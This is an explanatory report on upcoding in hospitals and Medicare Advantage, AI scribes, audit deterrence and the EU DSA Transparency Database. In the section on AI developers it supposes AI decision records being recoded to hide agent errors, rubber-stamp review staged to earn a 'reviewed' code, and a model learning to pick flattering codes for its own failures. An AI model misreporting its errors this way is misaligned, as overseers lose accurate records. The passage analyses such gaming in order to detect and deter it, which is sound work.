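An insurer can also search its stored text for a failure it already suspects. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does this with public incident reports. Practitioners have no common set of incident types, so the framework lets analysts define their own in a structured question. Evaluating one question takes one to two hours, and 35 of 44 people surveyed said they would have time for that. This method works well for tracking a known problem but cannot find one that nobody has thought to ask about.

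Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. The traces contain names, addresses, photographs of people's homes and sometimes details of illness or debt. Removing the names helps, but outsiders can sometimes still work out whom a record describes. The same conflict arises in health statistics. Johnson and colleagues prefer to use individual death certificates that list every condition when redistributing deaths, but privacy rules make such data difficult to obtain.

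A reasonable compromise is to keep every trace for a limited time, perhaps the six months that EU law requires for high-risk systems, and after that only the residual records and a random 5% of the others, with direct identifiers removed. In a normal month, about 800 of 10,000 traces would be kept. If a forced fit is discovered a year later, the sample will contain roughly one case for each month in which it occurred. The insurer could then estimate when the problem began and how common it was, but could no longer identify most of the customers whose claims it had wrongly denied. For decisions that people may have the right to challenge years later, it may therefore have good reason to keep the full traces longer, with strict limits on who can open them.

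## Upcoding when money or ratings depend on a code

Hospitals and health insurers often gain from the codes they report, unlike the hurried coder who filed an odd denial under "poor maintenance". Upcoding means choosing codes that bring more money or a better rating than the case supports, and researchers have studied it for more than forty years.

### How a code turns into money

When hospitals are paid by diagnosis-related group (DRG), they earn more for a stay if secondary diagnoses move it into a higher tier of its DRG. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, a report from the association of Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, explains that the higher payment is meant to cover the extra resources that complicated patients need. But the hospital receives it whether or not the patient cost more to treat.

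Under payment by risk score, a health plan receives a fixed yearly amount for each member, adjusted for how ill the member appears to be. Without the adjustment, plans would profit most by recruiting healthy people. The largest example is Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives an example in 2022 prices. A plan receives $6,726 for an 80-year-old man's age and sex and $1,284 for his uncomplicated diabetes, or $8,010 in all. If the plan also reports that he has vascular disease, it receives another $3,620, for a total of $11,630.

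Traditional Medicare pays doctors mainly for procedures, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. A private plan has a strong reason to.

### Fuller records, better-paid codes and false codes

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses blood while giving birth. A code for acute anaemia from blood loss would put her hospital stay in a higher-paying group. The code could end up in her record in four different ways.

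| Behaviour | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller recording of real illness | Her blood count is clearly low. Doctors used to leave this out of the notes and now include it. | The laboratory result supports the code. |
| Choosing the best-paid defensible code | Her count is borderline. A general anaemia code would also fit, but the acute one pays more. | Her record looks fine, but across many borderline cases the choices all go the same way. |
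| Recording without support | Her count is normal, and the coder enters the code anyway. | Nothing in the chart supports the code. |
| Changing care to justify a code | The hospital gives her a transfusion she doesn't need. | The chart supports the code, so a reviewer has to ask whether she needed the treatment. |

A code recorded without support is plainly false. Choosing the best-paid defensible code is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement between coders, at least in a single case. Changing care may be the worst of the four for the patient, but the record stays accurate. Coding intensity, the number of diagnoses recorded for comparable patients, can rise through any of the four, so a rise doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

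A payer can overpay for accurately coded patients if it set its prices using less complete records. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have a condition that adds $4,000 to a basic cost of $10,000, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of those 20. The patients with the code cost $14,000 each. The other 90, including the 10 unrecorded cases, cost $10,444 on average, so the payer prices the code at the difference, $3,556. A private plan then takes on an identical group of 100 patients and correctly records all 20 cases. It receives 100 × $10,444 + 20 × $3,556, or about $1,115,500, for patients who cost $1,080,000, so the payer overpays by 3.3%.

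### How hospitals responded to prices

In 1981, two years before Medicare began to pay by DRG, the American physician Donald Simborg warned of "DRG creep" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He meant a deliberate, systematic shift in the cases a hospital reports, made to raise its income. Small differences in the wording of a diagnosis would greatly affect the hospital's finances, even though they mattered little to the patient. His prediction could not be tested well until prices changed for reasons unrelated to patients' health.

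The economist Leemore Dafny analysed such a change in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). Many DRGs came in pairs, and the better-paid group in each pair covered patients who had complications or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule. The better-paid groups now covered only patients with complications, so Medicare recalculated the prices, and the price gap widened much more in some pairs than in others. The reform caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions.

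Dafny found that the share of patients with recorded complications rose most where the payment gap had widened most, especially in for-profit hospitals. If hospitals had coded without regard to money, the size of the gap should not have affected this share. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients or gave them more or better care, so the response was mainly a change in codes. The study can't show how many of the extra complications were real ones that hospitals had previously left out.

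Measured quantities can be upcoded too. Since 2003, German hospitals have received sharply higher payments for newborns below each of eight birth-weight thresholds. A hospital is paid more for a 1,510-gram baby if it records the weight as 1,490 grams. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein, in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (2015), compared recorded weights before and after the change. They estimated that hospitals had moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class and gained more than €100 million.

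The shifts were more common at thresholds where the payment rose more, and in hospitals that went on to treat the baby and so received the money. Staff were also more likely to make them for babies who would probably need expensive treatment. Some staff may have thought they were correcting a crude tariff, but the shifts still corrupted the birth statistics.

### A rating at stake in England

English hospitals had a reason to adjust their codes even when no payment depended on them. The hospital standardized mortality ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts for similar patients, multiplied by 100. A ratio well above 100 can lead to bad headlines and an inspection. The model assigned a much higher risk of death to patients with the ICD-10 code for palliative care, Z51.5.

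Suppose a hospital has 500 deaths against an expected 450, which gives a ratio of 111. Coders then add the palliative code to 150 patients, and the model raises each one's estimated risk of death from 30% to 80%. The expected number rises by 75 to 525, and the ratio falls to 95 even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

In 2010, the journalist Nigel Hawkes reported in the *BMJ* that use of the palliative care code had risen steeply at some hospitals with poor mortality ratios. National guidance on when to use the code had also changed a few years earlier, so part of the rise may have been proper recording. When the National Health Service introduced an official death indicator in 2011, it did not adjust for palliative care codes. This removed the incentive to overuse the code, but a hospital that admits many dying patients can now look worse than it is.

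### Medicare Advantage

Private Medicare plans are the best-measured case of upcoding because traditional Medicare provides a comparison group with much weaker incentives to upcode. The comparison is still difficult because people who choose a private plan may be healthier or sicker than those who don't.

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton dealt with this problem in *Upcoding* (2020) by studying whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's average health stays the same. If its average risk score rises anyway, the plans must be recording the same people differently. For example, if private plans score everyone 10% higher and their share of the county grows from 20% to 40%, the average score rises by about 2%. They concluded that private plans gave people scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC,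 the study's results show scores growing about 6% faster in a person's first year in a private plan and about 2% faster in the second.

MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay private plans 14%, or $76 billion, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. About $22 billion of this comes from coding intensity. The larger part, $57 billion, arises because people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plans do anything. (Without these two effects, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

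The $22 billion remains after a correction. The law requires the government to cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9%, and it has never cut them by more than the minimum. MedPAC projects that the plans' scores will be about 10% too high in 2026, which leaves

1.10 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.035,

or 3.5% too much. MedPAC rounds this to 4% because its unrounded estimate is slightly above 10%. A cut of 10% would overshoot, since it would apply to the inflated score. MedPAC calculates that the right cut would be 9.3%.

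### What V28 changed

The leftover percentage was much larger in 2023, at 10%. Most of the fall comes from V28, a new version of the formula that turns diagnoses into risk scores. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, phased it in by thirds from 2024 to 2026.

V28 targets diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. CMS removed some of them, such as angina (a type of chest pain), which plans with high coding intensity had reported 2.5 times as often. It also gave all levels of diabetes the same value, because plans reported complicated diabetes unusually often and uncomplicated diabetes unusually rarely. The vascular disease category, worth $3,620 in the example of the 80-year-old, became much narrower, according to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization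 KFF.

MedPAC scored the same 2024 diagnoses under both versions. Before the 5.9% cut, private plans' scores were about 18% too high under the old formula and about 9% too high under V28. The insurers that had coded most intensively generally had the largest drops. But three insurers with nearly identical figures under the old formula (14.5% to 14.9%) had figures of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

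The improvement may not last. In 2016 only 2% remained after the statutory cut, and plans then spent years getting better at finding diagnoses. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that companies already sell training, manuals and AI tools designed for V28. MedPAC also projected its 2026 figure from one year of V28 data, without explicitly allowing for how plans will respond.

### The insurers' objections

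AHIP, the insurers' association, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS could have made a bigger cut but looked at the data and found 5.9% sufficient. Later work by CMS staff undermines this argument. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that the staff estimated coding still inflated payments by 10% in 2022 after the cut, the same as MedPAC's figure. The staff also calculated that V28 would have reduced this to 1.5–2.0% if it had been fully in force that year. MedPAC's 4% figure for 2026 is compatible with that range if coding intensity kept growing after 2022.

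Insurers also cite a study by the data company Inovalon, which found that private plans attract people with higher medical costs and save Medicare money. It compared 10,287 people who joined a private plan on turning 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. The Schaeffer Center article responds that new retirees with continuous earlier insurance are a poor sample of the plans' 35 million members, many of whom are much older or disabled. This objection seems right, though the article's authors are not neutral. One is a former vice chair of MedPAC, and both worked on research that insurers have attacked.

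Another criticism is that MedPAC generalizes from people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Brian Miller, a MedPAC commissioner, called them a "narrow and biased sample", Healthcare Dive reported, though he agreed that some plans receive too much. But MedPAC uses the switchers to estimate the $57 billion, not the $22 billion for coding. For the coding estimate, it assumes that people in the two programmes are equally ill on average if they match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution.

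If private plans' members were really sicker, MedPAC would wrongly attribute the difference to coding. The best check is evidence that doesn't come from insurers. One study that MedPAC cites used laboratory data and medical records, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans. But another study found that plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. The laboratory study did find more diabetes in private plans, so coding doesn't explain every difference. The evidence that coding inflates payments is strong, but the amount is less certain.

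### AI note-taking tools

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. They can add diagnoses and detail that a busy doctor would have left out, and some suggest billing codes. As a result, they can affect both kinds of payment.

The most careful study is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, San Francisco. It followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared how billing changed over time in the two groups. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the units in which US payers measure a doctor's services), worth $3,044 a year. Insurers did not refuse their claims more often.

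Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week. If an average visit brings about two units, the extra visits account for roughly 1.6 of the 1.81 additional units, so upcoding could explain little of the increase. Units per visit rose by only 0.04. But doctors chose whether to use the tool, all of them worked for one health system, and the results could not show whether codes had become more accurate or inflated.

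Other reports give larger effects on weaker evidence. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a health system in Virginia where doctors billed for 11% more work and the number of diagnoses per visit relevant to risk scores rose by 14%. Those figures appeared on the scribe vendor's website. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a gain of $1,004 per provider per month at one health system, about four times the San Francisco figure.

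Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, before most scribes were introduced. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require something like a conspiracy across unrelated hospitals. This is unconvincing as a defence against upcoding more generally, because codes can drift upwards everywhere without a conspiracy if vendors advertise higher revenue and hospitals buy on that basis.

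Insurers examining upcoding have focused on childbirth. At the 10% of hospitals where case complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with a code for acute anaemia from blood loss rose from about 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents insurers, reported that many of these patients never received the treatment it would expect, such as a transfusion. It estimates that AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide.

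The anaemia figures look suspicious, but the researchers selected the hospitals for rising complexity, so some rise in secondary diagnoses was almost guaranteed. Mild anaemia after childbirth also often needs only iron tablets. The pattern alone doesn't show that AI caused the change.

Billing companies say that their tools correct years of incomplete documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association calls the claims against the tools unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), but ageing can't explain much of a change in young mothers over less than three years. Still, when the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought hospitals and insurers together in January 2026 (*Administrative AI*, 2026), both sides agreed that coding intensity had risen as scribes spread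 (Axios, *Future of Health Care*).

Some insurers have responded with their own automation. In October 2025 Cigna began to reduce many high-level claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported them. Dai and colleagues warn that hospitals which adopt scribes late may miss the temporary gain but still receive the lower rates that follow. A small clinic that has never changed its coding could therefore be paid less because other providers coded at higher levels.

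An auditor could settle many disputes about individual codes by comparing the note with a recording of the visit. But *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, noted that some AI tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. It also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy.

### When an audit deters

Suppose a false code brings an organization a gain g. With probability p, an audit detects it, takes back g and adds a fine f. Otherwise the organization keeps the money. Its average result is

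(1 − p) × g − p × f,

which is positive as long as p < g / (g + f). For a gain of $3,000 and a fine of $9,000, the threshold is 3,000 / 12,000, or 25%. If the organization cares only about money, miscoding pays whenever the chance of detection is lower than that.

Without a fine, the threshold is 100%, because an organization that just has to return what it wrongly received risks only its legal costs and reputation.

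Medicare's routine audits have long been close to this situation. For payment years up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of private plans' contracts each year, checked 201 members in each, and could recover only the overpayments for those members. In a contract with 50,000 members, the chance that an audit would reach a given member's record was about one in 5,000. A fine would have to be about $15 million to deter a $3,000 false code at those odds. Audits of 37 contracts for 2007 found overpayments well above 10% in most of them but recovered only $13.7 million.

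With extrapolation, auditors who find that 8% of the payments in a sample lack support can reclaim 8% of the payments across the whole contract. The deterrent then depends mainly on the chance that they audit the contract at all. CMS adopted a rule allowing extrapolation in 2023, but a federal court struck it down on procedural grounds in September 2025, and CMS has appealed. CMS has also said that it will audit all contracts instead of a small share.

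The largest penalties come from lawsuits. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that runs both health plans and medical practices, agreed to pay a record $556 million to settle federal allegations of upcoding, Healthcare Dive reported. The settlement did not establish liability. For comparison, MedPAC estimates that coding intensity raised payments to all private plans by $233 billion between 2007 and 2026. Much of that money may have been paid for accurate diagnoses, and audits and lawsuits cannot recover those payments.

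A high fine also punishes honest mistakes. If competent coders often disagree about a code, an auditor will sometimes reject a code that somebody chose in good faith. A careful organization may respond by leaving out diagnoses it could justify. Large fines therefore suit clearly defined codes better than vaguely defined ones.

### Other remedies

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
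| Audits with fines | They target codes that the record does not support. | They are slow and expensive, and do little about defensible codes or unnecessary care. |
| Removing pliable codes from the formula | It takes away the reward for codes that are easy to stretch. | Patients who really have the condition no longer bring extra money, and plans look for other codes. |
| An across-the-board cut | It is cheap and also corrects for accurate but fuller coding. | Organizations that code modestly pay for those that code aggressively. |
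| Separating the coder from the beneficiary | It weakens the motive itself. | The independent coder needs access to the case and somebody to pay for the work. |

An across-the-board cut is unfair because plans code differently. After the 5.9% cut, a plan that codes like traditional Medicare is underpaid by 5.9%, while one that codes 20% more receives 1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129, or 12.9% too much. Raising the cut to 9.3% would correct total payments, but the first plan would then be underpaid by 9.3% and the second still overpaid by 8.8%. This gap is large enough to affect competition, since plans can spend the extra money on dental care and other benefits that attract members. MedPAC describes an alternative that cuts payments more for groups of plans that code more. This is fairer, although a plan may still gain by coding a little more than others in its group.

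Removing codes is more precise, but plans can work around it. Many plans search members' old medical records for diagnoses that no doctor reported, which is known as chart review. MedPAC found that these reviews brought plans about $24 billion in 2023. From 2027, CMS will ignore chart-review diagnoses that a plan can't link to a visit, and it expects this to lower payments by about 1.5%. In *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, Fiedler (2026) warns that insurers may simply link the records to visits or persuade doctors to report the diagnoses. The government would then save less than it expects, and everyone would have more paperwork. He suggests that a larger general cut might achieve as much without the extra paperwork.

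Studies in which the coder is also the beneficiary support separating the two. MedPAC describes a working paper on doctors who joined corporate practices, which often share in the plans' payments. The risk scores of these doctors' private-plan patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. The German hospitals that shifted weights most were also the ones that would receive the money. A payer can get some of the benefit of separation by using data that exist for another purpose, such as prescriptions or laboratory results. But if prescriptions raise payments, plans have a reason to encourage more of them.

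These remedies work best in combination. Independent coding plus audits is probably the best choice for a code set with few users and clear definitions. But when an old price is wrong because millions of records have become more complete while staying accurate, audits won't help, and the payer has to change the price.

### When an AI developer benefits from the code

An AI developer can face similar incentives if a legal duty, a safety rating or a bonus depends on logged codes. Suppose the home insurer buys its claims agent from a developer and pays a bonus of €50,000 in any month when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 records carry the code "agent error". The developer's software assigns the codes. One month there are 104 errors. The developer recodes five of them as "unclear invoice" and gets the bonus, so each changed code is worth €10,000, even though the errors may be minor. The insurer should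 check whether monthly error counts cluster just below 100, as with the newborns' weights. It could also reduce the problem by making the bonus change gradually with the number of errors. A law that requires a report for every incident coded "serious" would create the same problem.

Each of the four behaviours has an equivalent. Better logging may honestly reveal more errors, so a developer that improves its records can look worse than a careless competitor. A developer can choose the mildest defensible code or enter a false one. It can also change what the agent does to earn a code, for example by sending every denial to a person who approves it within two seconds, so that the record truthfully says "reviewed by a person". (If developers also train a model against its own codes, the model may learn to choose flattering ones, which is a separate problem.)

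Hospitals and health plans mostly gain by adding diagnoses, while AI developers will often gain by leaving out a failure or describing it as something milder. An auditor of diagnosis codes can therefore start from the codes that were reported and look for evidence. An auditor of AI decision records who checks only those coded "agent error" will miss failures that were left uncoded or given a milder code, so the sample has to come from all the records.

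If the insurer rechecks a random 5% of them, it has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. By the audit condition, the fine would then have to be at least €171,000 to make the recoding unprofitable. This assumes that the auditor recognizes the change as dishonest, which is doubtful for a single record. The direction of many disagreements is better evidence. Suppose the auditor disagrees with 20 codes over a year, and the developer's choice favoured the developer in 18 of them. If honest disagreements go either way equally often, the chance of a split at least this favourable to the developer is about 1 in 5,000. An ambiguous rule could also push honest coders in one direction, so the insurer should check the rule's wording before accusing anyone.

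An across-the-board correction would work less well for AI incidents. MedPAC can estimate inflation by comparison with traditional Medicare, which covers tens of millions of people whose doctors have little reason to add diagnoses. No such group exists for AI incidents, and a handful of developers is too few for a reliable average. The insurer can create a small comparison by paying an independent coder, who doesn't know which codes affect the bonus, to classify a random sample from the raw traces.

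Independent coding should be much cheaper than in medicine, since a second model can do most of it. That model should come from someone with no share in the bonus, and people still need to check part of its work. The second model also needs complete traces, which the developer may control. If a false code brings a fine and a missing trace does not, the developer has a reason to discard traces that would expose false codes. The contract can remove that incentive by treating every missing trace as a failed audit.

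## How companies fill in compulsory records of automated decisions

The home insurer can write its code set into a contract and change the codes when they stop working, but online platforms in the EU must all use the set that the European Commission wrote. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a social network, marketplace or app store to give the affected user a statement of reasons whenever it removes a post, hides a listing or suspends an account. The platform must also send a version without personal data to a public database.

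The DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023 for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in February 2024 for other online platforms. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. The database is the largest test so far of fixed codes for decisions that software often makes.

### What a statement contains

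The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes 35 possible fields for a statement. The platform must name at least one restriction, such as removing content or suspending an account. It must choose between two grounds, "illegal content" and "content incompatible with terms and conditions", cite the law or clause, and explain why the content breaks it. It must also choose a category, describe the facts it relied on in up to 5,000 characters, and say whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. A link to the rule, extra categories and more detailed keywords are optional. No field records the AI model or its version, so readers can't tell which system made an automated decision.

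There are 17 categories by the count of Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. Fourteen name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as violence, scams or unsafe products. The other three are residual: "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", "not captured by any high-level category", and a category for complaints that did not specify the type of illegal content. (The Commission's documentation lists only 16, without "not captured".)

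Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions. Their formats used to differ so much that comparing the reports with the database took a lot of manual work. Since 1 July 2025, all platforms have had to use one template to collect the data for their reports. The European Commission also changed the database's categories and keywords to match the template, so that researchers could check the reports against the database at scale, as its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains.

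### What the 99.8% figure measures

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that the largest platforms submitted to the database between 19 and 28 November 2023. The platforms said that the content broke their own terms in 99.8% of the statements, and that it was illegal in only 0.2%.

The 99.8% comes from the field for the ground, which has only two values, and it shows that platforms almost always enforced their contracts instead of the law. Ranucci and colleagues treat it as the share of statements in the residual category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", but it doesn't measure how often platforms used a residual category. If a video site removes footage of a street fight under its own rules, the ground is "incompatible with terms" and the category can still be "violence".

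Kaushal and colleagues found better evidence in the free text that the records were uninformative. Google Shopping, which submitted just over half of all the statements, described the facts with the same text 99.5% of the time. The text lists kinds of information that Google may consider, such as product data and website quality, so nobody can tell from it which of them mattered in a given case. TikTok wrote only "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts. The optional link to the rule was empty 99.9% of the time.

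Repetition can be reasonable, since a thousand images with the same defect deserve the same explanation. Some of these platforms were also more specific in another field. Google Shopping gave "promotional overlay on image" as the contractual ground in 37% of its cases, so a seller could see what to fix. Facebook, by contrast, cited the same section of its terms every time. The sample covers ten days, two months after the database opened, so it is best read as a record of the largest platforms' early reporting.

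### Categories that overlap

Ranucci and colleagues asked whether the categories fit the rules that platforms enforce. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 very large services, split them into passages and had GPT-4.1 assign each passage to every category it matched. Of the 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", more than to any other category.

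This is weak evidence about the categories. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's choices, and agreed with about 30% of those choices overall but only 12% where the model had chosen the residual category. When the researcher rejected the residual category, they usually chose a specific one instead, which suggests that a careful reader could often find a better fit. The study also covers the wording of contracts, so it can't show what platforms enter when they remove something.

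The published list provides stronger evidence. Ranucci and colleagues point out that the keywords under the residual category cover nudity, age limits, and products or services that the platform doesn't allow. The specific categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products cover much of the same content. A marketplace that removes a listing for a banned knife could justify either code. The word "other" implies that the platform should try the specific categories first, but the keywords suggest using the residual category for some of the same content.

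The list also has gaps. Fourteen of its categories are about harm, but many contract clauses cover other matters. A marketplace that suspends a seller for failing to verify an address has no obvious category except the residual one. Ranucci and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a second compulsory field for the kind of rule (harm-based, commercial, procedural or about eligibility). This seems sensible, because it would separate routine paperwork from harmful content without lengthening the list of harms.

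### Two records of the same decisions

In the database's first 100 days, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2025) found that a remarkable share were inconsistent and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most problems. The common template let researchers repeat the check by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same eight platforms' transparency reports for that period.

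The two should give similar totals for decisions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. For some platforms they do:

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
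| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Labelling could explain some of the gap. Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million database entries to notices from users and others, but only 2,961 actions in its report. Labelling can't explain most of the gap, though, because Snapchat's database entries total 2.45 million, compared with 19.79 million actions in its report.

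X's entries are hard to believe for another reason. X marked nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or manipulated content. In almost all of them, it also reported that it made the decision without any automation on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

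Many statements also arrived late, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay". The median delay was 31 days at X and almost 18 at TikTok, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs the same day.

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which of two conflicting totals is right, or why they differ. A platform may, for instance, count one decision about an account as many decisions about posts, or its reports and database entries may come from separate teams that interpret the rules differently. X's reports were much more complete than its database entries, which makes separate teams plausible. The comparison also misses any decision that a platform leaves out of both records. Still, the common template has clearly not produced consistent data. All eight platforms now use the same labels but don't seem to mean the same things by them.

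### Ten questions for a decision record

Comparing totals can't show whether a single statement is useful to the person who receives it. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, proposes a standard for judging this. Under this standard, a decision record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far it reaches, work through it again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and includes each one because leaving it unanswered would make at least one of the uses impossible.

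The table applies them to the insurer's denial of the kitchen-floor claim. The last two columns give Brandes's findings on whether the EU database's fields have room for an answer and how many of 25 real statements contained a full answer.

| Question | A possible answer in the kitchen-floor case | Room in the EU fields | Full answers, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The claims agent asserted that the gradual-leak exclusion applies. | partly | 7 |
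| Why was it not already settled? | The evidence suggests a slow leak but doesn't prove one. | no | 0 |
| On what material was it decided? | Two photographs, the plumber's invoice and the policy. | yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The agent, with no human review. | yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, applied how? | The gradual-leak clause, because stains and corrosion suggested months of leaking. | yes | 7 |
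| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | The insurer pays nothing on this claim. | yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That the customer lied or neglected the pipes. | partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No new evidence shows that the leak was sudden. | no | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, by running the same version on the stored files, though its output may vary. | no | 0 |
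| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | With a claims handler, by sending evidence of the leak's age. | no | 0 |

Brandes chose the 25 statements by putting the database's 396 listed platforms in random order and taking one statement from each in turn, nearly all from 2 November 2026. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen statements had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. Most of these repeated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule.

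The result depends on how much detail counts as a reason. Brandes counted "Photo Quality Issue" as an explanation for rejecting a photograph. Under a stricter reading, which required a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 statements fell short. The exception concerned a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. Before sampling, Brandes had expected most statements to explain how the rule applied, and the result contradicted that. But the sample gives a small marketplace the same weight as Pinterest, so 18 in 25 is not an estimate for all 4.7 billion statements. No one else has repeated the grading, and Brandes wrote the questions with his own earlier record format in mind.

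### Complete, useful, true and right

In one of the 25 statements, the required field for the facts contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty". A program that looks for blank fields would accept it. Brandes uses four terms to separate what can go wrong with a record:

- **Conformance** means that the record passes mechanical checks, for example that every required field has an entry. "VIDE" passes.
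- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough to use. "VIDE" fails, and so would "policy conditions not met" in a denial letter. Judging this takes a reader.
- **Fidelity** means that the record is true. If it says that a claims handler reviewed the denial and nobody did, it fails, however detailed it is.
- **Merits** are whether the decision itself was right. A record can describe a bad decision accurately and in full.

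A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity. The decision it records can still be wrong, because part of the record's purpose is to let somebody find the mistake. In one of Brandes's invented examples, a system flags a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began. The record lists a start date later than the change, so a reader who applies the rule to the dates will see the error and know where to object.

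Brandes also took a true record of a disputed label and rewrote the dissenting vote as agreement. The false version passed every mechanical check and reads well. To expose it, someone would need a record that the decider didn't write, such as the log of the original votes. X's claim to have moderated nearly everything by hand is probably a failure of fidelity too, and outsiders became suspicious because the dates made it implausible.

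The public database is weakest on fidelity. It leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so an outsider can't check whether a post coded "violence" was violent, whereas a hospital auditor can ask for the patient's chart.

### What record-keeping does to the people who keep records

A duty to keep records can also change the work the records describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. Many of the examples were improvements, such as more careful handling of customers' orders.

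Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes" to records to meet performance targets and reversing them after the audit. The developer in the previous section who recoded errors to earn a bonus did something similar. A single account can't show how common such falsification is. The 23 reports can't either, because resistance also includes much milder acts, such as avoiding an unfamiliar system.

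The motive may have more to do with managers than with the regulator. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organization used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If an insurer's claims handlers know that every correction will count in their appraisal, some will correct less or record less. Keeping the records out of staff appraisals would probably improve the data.

The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and few are likely to moderate content for a large platform. They also described their own workplaces. The survey is evidence that both kinds of change occur, but the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

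### Why so many statements explain so little

Poor categories explain some of the vagueness. More than three quarters of Facebook's and Instagram's statements in late 2025 gave the content type as "other", and the platforms labelled all of these as accounts. The list of content types includes text, images and apps but not accounts, so "other" was the correct code. Better categories would fix this, but they would not have stopped Facebook from describing the facts of millions of decisions with one of two sentences, because that field is free text.

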